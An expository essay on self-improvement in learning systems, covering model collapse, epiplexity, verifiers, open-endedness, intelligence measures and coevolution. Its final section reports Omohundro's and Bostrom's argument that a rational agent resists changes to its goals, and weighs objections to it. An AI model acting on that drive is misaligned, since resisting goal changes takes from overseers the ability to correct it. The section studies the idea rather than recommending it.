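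| Rounds completed | Gap left with a constant share of 1% | Gap left with a share of 1/(t + 2) | Gap left with a share of 1/(t + 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In the last two columns, the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. When the share is 1/(t + 2), the gap still disappears completely, because the sum of the shares (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) grows without limit. When the share is 1/(t + 2)², the sum is only about 0.64, and half of the original gap remains.

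These figures assume that the model learns each mixture perfectly. With finite samples, each round also adds noise, which the outside data must outweigh. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still disappears if the sum of the outside shares over all rounds grows without limit and the number of outside samples per round keeps growing. For example, a round with 10,000 samples and an outside share of 1% has about 100 outside samples, and later rounds need more. The outside share can still fall toward zero under these conditions.

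The model represents outside input only as a share of the training data. AlphaZero trains on no outside games, but the rules still determine who wins each game it plays against itself, and those results correct its play.

### How AlphaZero learns so much from short rules

The *data-processing inequality* limits what any learner can extract from its inputs. Suppose M is an unknown fact, D is the learner's data, B is its background knowledge, and Y is whatever it computes from D and B. Then

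I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B),

where the mutual information I is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For example, suppose somebody flips a fair coin and sends the learner a report that is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. The learner can analyze it for a year without getting more than 0.53 bits out of it, though a second, independent report would help.

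*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle that arises when this reasoning is applied to AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the program that trains AlphaZero are both short. Anyone with both, and the starting number for the program's random choices, could rerun the training and get the same network. By the standard measures, the network therefore contains hardly any information beyond those short inputs, yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any human.

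The standard measures assume a learner with unlimited computing power, which can immediately work out the best move in every game position from the rules. A real learner has to search for it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of positions, one of which holds a mark. A learner that reads a whole row of eight positions finds out where the mark is and so gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

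Suppose the learner has time to inspect only four positions. Half the time it finds the mark and gains all 3 bits. Otherwise it knows that the mark is in one of the other four positions, which is worth 1 bit. On average it gains 2 bits. In general, inspecting b of n positions yields

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits.

The row always contains 3 bits, and further inspection only gives the learner access to more of them. Similarly, each game AlphaZero plays gives it access to something the rules already implied. The analogy is incomplete because AlphaZero can play only a tiny fraction of the possible games and has to find patterns that carry over to positions it has never seen.

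### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed *epiplexity* in January 2026 to measure such patterns. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P.

The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the learner. A million coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. The sequence 010101… has little entropy and little epiplexity.

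Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One rough method adds up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss is above its final value. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the average excess is 1 bit and the estimate is a million bits. Random data give an estimate of about zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data give a small one because the loss falls almost at once.

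In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. These three values have eight possible combinations, so a rule can be written in eight bits. The team applied three such rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

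| Rule | Pattern it produces | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and repeating | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but a learner that makes its own data could also use its computation to produce data like rule 30's. For example, a proposer could stop Absolute Zero's solver from learning by giving it scrambled programs.

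Another experiment with rule 54 shows why the time limit matters. With little computing power, the best models predicted the last row directly, probably by learning which shapes recur and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. Applying the rule 48 times takes a much shorter program than describing all the shapes, but it needs more computation. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited computing power could search every continuation and would not need strategy.

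Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but not whether that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess records in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. Models trained on that format were better at estimating which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

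### Verdicts and observations

The outcome of a finished chess game follows from its moves and the rules, the output of a Python program from its code and input, and a proof checker's verdict from the proof and the axioms. A learner that knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could work out these results itself, so it would learn nothing new from them. A real learner benefits from them because it makes mistakes and can't work everything out.

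Observations add facts that the learner's rules don't imply. For example, a learner can't find out which bugs people tend to write just by running Python, because programs with unlikely bugs also follow Python's rules. The 900 reference bugs in the experiments by Choi and colleagues supplied some of this information. A learner that studies chemistry could similarly get new facts from a thermometer reading or a failed laboratory experiment.

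People can also supply information that the rules already imply. The ring positions that KataGo's developers added to its training contained no new facts about Go. KataGo could in principle have found them by itself, but self-play had failed to do so, and adding them made further search unnecessary.

The same source can provide both kinds of input. A language model that only partly knows Python will learn from an interpreter both facts about the language and the results of particular programs. A simulator computes the consequences of its own physics, but only measurements can show whether real robots behave the same way.

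The solver's own answers determine R-Zero's majority vote, so the vote provides no independent verdicts or observations. By the data-processing inequality, it can't add information about mathematics. It can make the model's existing knowledge easier to use, which is probably how R-Zero's solver improved at first.

A human judge can give a model new information even by answering only yes or no. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, an outside verifier rejects some of it, and the model trains on the rest. They proved that, for linear regression, the model's estimates eventually converge to the verifier's. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates converge but not the values they converge to.

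The same inaccurate verifier can help a weak model and harm a strong one. For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2, but the verifier's estimate is 2.3. The verifier will move a model that starts at 3 to 2.3, which reduces the model's error from 1 to 0.3. It will also move a model that starts at 2.1 to 2.3, which raises that model's error from 0.1 to 0.3.

Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on an image generator that they first trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered images, it produced digits that looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. The verifier in effect supplied information about digits that the 500 images didn't contain.

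### What enters each system

The table compares six systems. "Prior human data" means examples that people produced, such as text, code or games, and excludes the rules and simulators that people built.

| System | Source of tasks | Verifier | External measure | Prior human data | Observed plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Rules of the game | Matches against other programs | None | None reported |
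| POET | Random changes to earlier obstacle courses | Score in a physics simulator | None for its count of new courses | None | Count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations; Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000 |
| PAIRED | A network that builds mazes | Reaching the goal in the simulator | Mazes designed by people | None | None reported |
| Absolute Zero | The model's own puzzles, starting from one trivial program | Python interpreter | Coding and mathematics tests | Pretraining on text and code | Smallest Coder model leveled off after about 200 steps |
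| R-Zero | The proposer's questions | Majority vote of the solver's answers | Mathematics tests | Pretraining on text and code | Peaked after one to three rounds, depending on model size |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | The proposer's specifications, starting from human-written problems | The program verifier Verus | Two programming tests | Pretraining and the starting problems | One test score stayed at about 14% as the number of specifications grew; the other kept rising |

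The plateaus are hard to compare because the systems count progress in different units and ran for different lengths of time. A system with no reported plateau may have stopped training before reaching one. In Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero, the larger Coder models kept improving after 200 steps on tests similar to their training puzzles, so the plateau there seems to depend on model size as well as outside input.

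The three systems without prior human data all have a complete simulator of their world. AlphaZero, for example, can try any move and see exactly what follows. Silver and colleagues gave it slightly more than the rules by adjusting the random noise in its search to the typical number of legal moves in each game and by designing the format in which the network receives the board.

The language-model systems have no such simulator for most of the subjects they are tested on. Absolute Zero's interpreter never checks mathematics problems written in English, yet its models improved at mathematics. By the data-processing inequality, any facts the models needed beyond what Python can supply must have come from pretraining. Training on the puzzles probably helped them use that knowledge more reliably.

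Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgment of its own work. In their survey, systems with stronger verifiers improve themselves more. They also cite evidence that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse when they try. But proof checkers and interpreters are available mainly in mathematics and programming, so the subject matter could explain part of the difference in self-improvement.

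Experiments that change only the verifier avoid this problem. Wilf and colleagues' model did far worse when it also trained on unverified programs. But a reliable verifier is not enough for lasting progress, since performance eventually declined even in the self-training loop that checked answers against the correct ones.

### How little outside input is enough

Published estimates of how much real data a model needs seem to conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replace all real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that models need more real data than earlier work implied, and notes evidence that small fixed shares of real data don't stop collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as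 little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress.

Part of the disagreement comes from researchers defining "collapse" differently. Some mean that the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean that the error stops falling as the dataset grows. A model can collapse in the second sense but not the first. In the regression example with accumulated data, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, but it never falls below the starting value either.

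*Position* (2025), a paper on what model collapse means, points out that a constant share of real data is sufficient to keep the error bounded but not necessary. When data accumulate, the original examples keep the error bounded even as their share of the total shrinks toward zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round adds too little fresh real data. No single minimum share applies to every training method.

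These results are about models that imitate data. A system with a reliable verifier can improve without outside examples, as AlphaZero did, or with almost none beyond its pretraining, as Absolute Zero did.

A few outside examples can also help a self-training model considerably when they guide which tasks it practices. R-Few used about 2,300 human questions this way, Choi and colleagues their 900 reference bugs, and CompassPlay only 32 solved problems.

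These small numbers leave out pretraining, which supplies far more outside information than anything added later. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. The results therefore show only that a language model needs little additional outside information once it has been pretrained.

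## Whether progress toward self-chosen goals counts as self-improvement

Outside tests showed that AlphaZero, Absolute Zero and R-Zero had improved, but POET and PowerPlay were measured only against what they had produced themselves. A learner that also sets its own criteria of success could keep meeting them without getting better at anything else. Whether that counts as self-improvement depends on who judges it and by what standard.

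### Schaul's outside observer

Schaul's definition of self-improvement relies on an observer outside the closed system, who measures the agent's performance by watching it or by testing a copy of it on chosen tasks. These measurements never reach the agent, which learns from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic.

Schaul argues that such an agent can master any capability the observer wants if its feedback stays informative and aligned with the observer's measure, its experience covers everything the observer cares about, and it has enough memory and computing power. R-Zero fell short on feedback because its votes became less accurate, and KataGo fell short on coverage because it lacked practice with ring positions. Schaul expects limits of scale to be temporary if computing power keeps growing, but more computing power doesn't fix bad feedback. Reinforcement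 learning corrects an agent's behavior according to its rewards, so an agent with a faulty reward function gets better at satisfying that function.

Schaul also considers agents that invent their own goals. An agent could write "language games", each with rules for a conversation and a way to score it. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for everything people want from an agent. But the agent also has to decide which games are worth playing, and that choice has no well-defined score. Schaul leaves open whether a substitute such as learning progress would be good enough.

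Whether progress toward self-chosen goals counts as self-improvement depends largely on what the observer wants. In PowerPlay's first experiment, a network learned labels made by reversing its own answers. This would be an improvement to an observer who wanted a network that could fit complicated boundaries, but not to one who wanted correct labels for real data. Schaul's definition can settle this only after someone has chosen the observer. If that observer averages scores over a set of tasks, the measure is J(θ, D) with a fixed D.

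### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also use an outside observer, but theirs makes predictions instead of scoring performance. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as successive versions of a Go program. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The sequence is

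- *novel* if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), and
- *learnable* if, for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. They are novel if there is always a later artifact that is harder for the observer to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict what comes next.

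A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and nothing later is harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't either, because past channels don't help predict the next one. If the observer can learn the rule for counting, the definition also excludes counting to ever larger numbers, which satisfied the definition by Sigaud and colleagues.

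But the definition does not require the system to get better at anything. Suppose a robot on an endless line flips a coin every minute and takes one step left or right. The best prediction of its future position is its current one, and the expected squared error is

ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

After ten steps, the observer's expected error is 10 for step 20 and 20 for step 30, so the sequence is novel. After 15 steps, the expected error for step 20 has fallen to 5, so the sequence is also learnable. The robot satisfies both conditions by wandering at random. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of unavoidable randomness from the error, which would exclude this robot, but the definition would still not include performance.

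A system can also improve without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues point out that AlphaZero would never seem novel to an observer who knew the perfect strategy for Go and predicted only how well each version would do against it. Human experts do find such programs novel and can learn from their games, so for them the training is open-ended. An average player may no longer be able to learn from the program once its play becomes too unusual.

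Hughes and colleagues also count POET as open-ended for a human observer. Its mutations produce unexpected courses, but each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors help the observer predict it. They expect POET to stop being open-ended once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, began to show less novelty after about a month of training, so they call it *finitely* open-ended over that time horizon.

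### A growing repertoire

PowerPlay's acceptance rule sets an internal standard, under which a new version must keep every listed skill and add one. If every task on the list stays solved, J(θ, D) cannot fall for any distribution D over those tasks, whichever of them an observer cares about.

*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) distinguishes between altering and elaborating a strategy. Suppose a robot has learned to dodge an opponent by going left, and the opponent starts to block that side. If the robot alters its strategy by going right instead, it will fail when the opponent changes sides again. It can handle both cases if it elaborates the strategy, learning to go right while keeping the ability to go left. The paper's method makes elaboration easier by adding neurons and connections to a network that already works.

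But the guarantee does not cover tasks outside the list, and even a growing lookup table of arbitrary pairs satisfies the rule.

A learner that forgets some skills can still increase its total number of skills, but that number depends on what counts as one skill. Playing chess could be one skill, or one skill for each opening. If every listed goal counts equally, a learner can raise its total by splitting a single skill into many small goals.

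### Measures with no list of tasks

It would be easier to compare learners with different goals if a measure could cover all tasks without anyone listing them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones:

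Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. A 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one.

The stated justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 as the next number, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. The weights reward agents that favor simple patterns.

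This measure is another fixed distribution. The agent's actions affect which situations it meets, but they don't change the weights. The environment also supplies the rewards, so reaching a self-chosen goal counts only if the environment happens to reward it.

The weights also depend on the choice of machine, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. This matters little for predicting sequences, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for intelligence scores. For any computable way of behaving, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as desired. Such a machine can put most of the weight on a world that permanently stops giving rewards as soon as the agent behaves differently.

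One proposal is to allow only machines that are easy to simulate on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the preference for simplicity because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments need more.

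In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalize. If two programs with the same starting knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The measure suits learners whose goals change, because it doesn't require them to keep any particular skill.

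But Chollet measures efficiency over a *scope* of tasks, and someone has to choose that scope. One program may learn board games quickly while another may learn languages quickly, so comparing them depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. In effect, the measure replaces the score s(θ, T) with the speed of learning T but keeps the distribution D. If the learner could choose the test tasks, it could appear efficient by picking trivial ones, such as memorizing new entries in a lookup table.

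### Better against which opponents

Researchers who study coevolution have the same problem, because a player's score depends on opponents that keep changing. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that "better" has no meaning until someone specifies a set of opponents and a way to combine the results against them. Suppose player A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats only A. Few people would call Z the better player, even though Z wins their match.

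Miconi distinguished local, historical and global progress, and the later study of robot predators and prey used this distinction. Natural selection directly produces only local progress, against current opponents. Experimenters can turn this into historical progress by keeping an archive of past opponents and making each new player face them. No method can guarantee global progress in the same way, because that would require testing players against opponents that nobody has found yet.

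Training that increases historical progress can even reduce global progress. Miconi describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots trained against an archive beat their own ancestors more reliably than robots trained without one did. In some conditions, though, the archive-trained robots lost to the others. As an archive grows, each new opponent makes up a smaller part of it, so training becomes more like practice on a fixed set of tasks.

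The criterion for choosing a champion also matters. Suppose a new player beats seven of the ten known opponents and the old champion beats six. The old champion could still beat more of all possible opponents, so a higher average against known opponents doesn't imply global progress. The computer scientist Sevan Ficici proved that the Nash equilibrium criterion avoids one form of this problem, because a champion that loses its place never regains it, however many new opponents are found.

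Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved robot predators and prey for 150,000 generations in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. With ordinary coevolution, the robots kept adapting to their current opponents but showed no historical or global progress. Another method trained robots against ten of 80 opponents, tested them against all 80, and discarded those that had improved only against the ten. This method produced both kinds of progress, though the statistical evidence for global progress ended at generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey.

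Even a generally strong player can have a specific weakness. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, one champion predator from the most successful method spun harmlessly in place whenever a particular prey moved back and forth.

### Dominance tournaments

Stanley and Miikkulainen developed a simpler way to track progress within one run of coevolution. Their simulated robots collect food for energy, and when two collide, the one with more energy wins. In a *dominance tournament*, the champion of the first generation becomes the first dominant strategy. A later champion becomes dominant only if it beats each earlier dominant strategy in a match of 288 games with different arrangements of food.

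Each strategy on the list beats all the earlier ones, so the list cannot contain a cycle. If a program's champions play rock, then paper, then scissors, paper joins the list because it beats rock, but scissors doesn't because it loses to rock. The list never grows beyond two strategies, however long the program repeats the cycle.

An earlier method, the master tournament, compares the champions of all generations and counts their wins. Stanley and Miikkulainen note that it would rank a strategy with 499 wins out of 500 above one with 498, even if the second beats the first in a direct match. In their experiment, each of 13 runs of 500 generations produced a list of 11 to 19 dominant strategies, averaging about 15.

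In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon warn that a dominance tournament does not show overall superiority. A strategy that was never on the list of dominant strategies may still beat the latest one added. For example, if rock and paper are on the list, a fourth move that beats both but loses to scissors would become the third dominant strategy. Both kinds of tournament also use opponents from a single run, so Miconi and Channon recommend testing champions against those from other runs.

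### A cross-test of two versions

The same kind of test can compare two versions of a learner that sets its own goals. If the old version sets itself 100 goals and the new version sets itself 100 different ones, experimenters can test both versions on both sets.

| | Old goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 10% |
| New version | 40% | 90% |

Each version solves 90% of its own goals, so this score alone would show no change. Splitting the change into learning and steering doesn't show whether the learner improved, because the result depends on which goals are used to measure learning. Learning is −50 points and steering is +50 if the old goals are used, but learning is +80 and steering is −80 if the new goals are used.

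If an observer gives the old goals a share w of the total weight, the old version scores 10 + 80w and the new one scores 90 − 50w. The new version scores higher if w is less than 8/13, or about 62%. With equal weights, it scores 65 and the old version scores 50.

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on how long the goals' descriptions are, which varies with the machine used to describe them. If each new goal takes one more bit to describe than each old one, the old goals get two-thirds of the weight, and the old version scores higher, 63.3 to 56.7. On a machine where each old goal takes one more bit, the new version scores higher, 73.3 to 36.7. These scores leave out all other environments, which the full measure would include.

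| Standard | Conclusion about the new version | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | Better if the old goals have less than 62% of the weight | The observer's weights, and scores on anything else the observer cares about |
| Novelty and learnability | None | An observer's errors in predicting a long series of versions |
| Repertoire with no losses | Worse, because it lost at least 50 old goals | Nothing |
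| Number of goals solved | Better, by 130 to 100 | Nothing |
| Average over all environments | Depends on the reference machine | Program lengths, and rewards in other environments |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | None | The practice each version needs to learn unfamiliar tasks |
| The old version's own goals | Worse, by 40% to 90% | Nothing |

In the terms used for coevolution, the new version has made local progress, because it does far better than the old one on current goals. It has also made historical progress if the criterion is average performance over all goals so far. Each version does better than the other on one of the two sets of goals, so a stricter criterion that required doing at least as well on both would not rank them. The table contains no evidence about global progress.

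The 40% score could also mean either that the new version has lost the ability to reach the old goals or that it no longer tries to. To find out, experimenters could reward it for reaching the old goals and see how quickly its score recovers. If it returned to 90% after a few attempts, it would have lost little ability.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if the new version solved every old goal that the old version solved, along with 90% of the new ones. It would then do at least as well as the old version however the two sets were weighted, even if only the old goals counted. An outside observer might still care about something else, so the experiment would also need a third set of tasks that neither version had chosen. Testing both versions on these tasks before and after equal practice would measure performance and learning efficiency.

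A finite test can only sample the environments in Legg and Hutter's average. Hughes and colleagues' definition also needs a record of how well an observer predicts successive versions, since performance scores alone can't show whether a system is open-ended.

### An agent that judges by its present goals

Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a rational agent will usually try to preserve its goals. It judges every change by its present goals, which a future self with different goals would probably do less to achieve. For example, an agent that loves books would resist a change that made it enjoy burning them. Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* and calls this tendency "goal-content integrity".

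In the cross-test, the old version would reject the change because it would expect success at its current goals to fall from 90% to 40%. The new version would count the same change as a gain from 10% to 90% at its own goals. A learner that changed its goals many times might reject each change beforehand and approve of it afterward.

One reply is that most self-chosen goals are only exercises. A chess player who stops practicing endgames and starts practicing openings still wants to win. Similarly, an agent that picks goals by learning progress keeps the same rule for choosing goals when it drops one it has mastered. The objection then applies only to changes in that rule. But on this view, the agent's progress has a fixed criterion, usually one that people wrote.

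Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent may have preferences about its own goals, just as a person may want to become more compassionate. Such an agent could count a change in its goals as an improvement by its current standards.

Their argument also concerns whether an agent would choose to change its goals, which is a separate question from whether the change is an improvement. The agent's old version is one possible observer, and it gives all the weight to the old goals. An observer who gives them half the weight would count the change as an improvement even if the old version would have refused it. A learner may also have no chance to refuse, since POET's walkers and Absolute Zero's solver don't decide whether to accept their own updates.

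The objection is hardest to answer when the learner replaces even its rule for choosing goals and no observer cares about both the old goals and the new ones. The two scores of 90% then come from unrelated tests, so comparing them does not measure progress.
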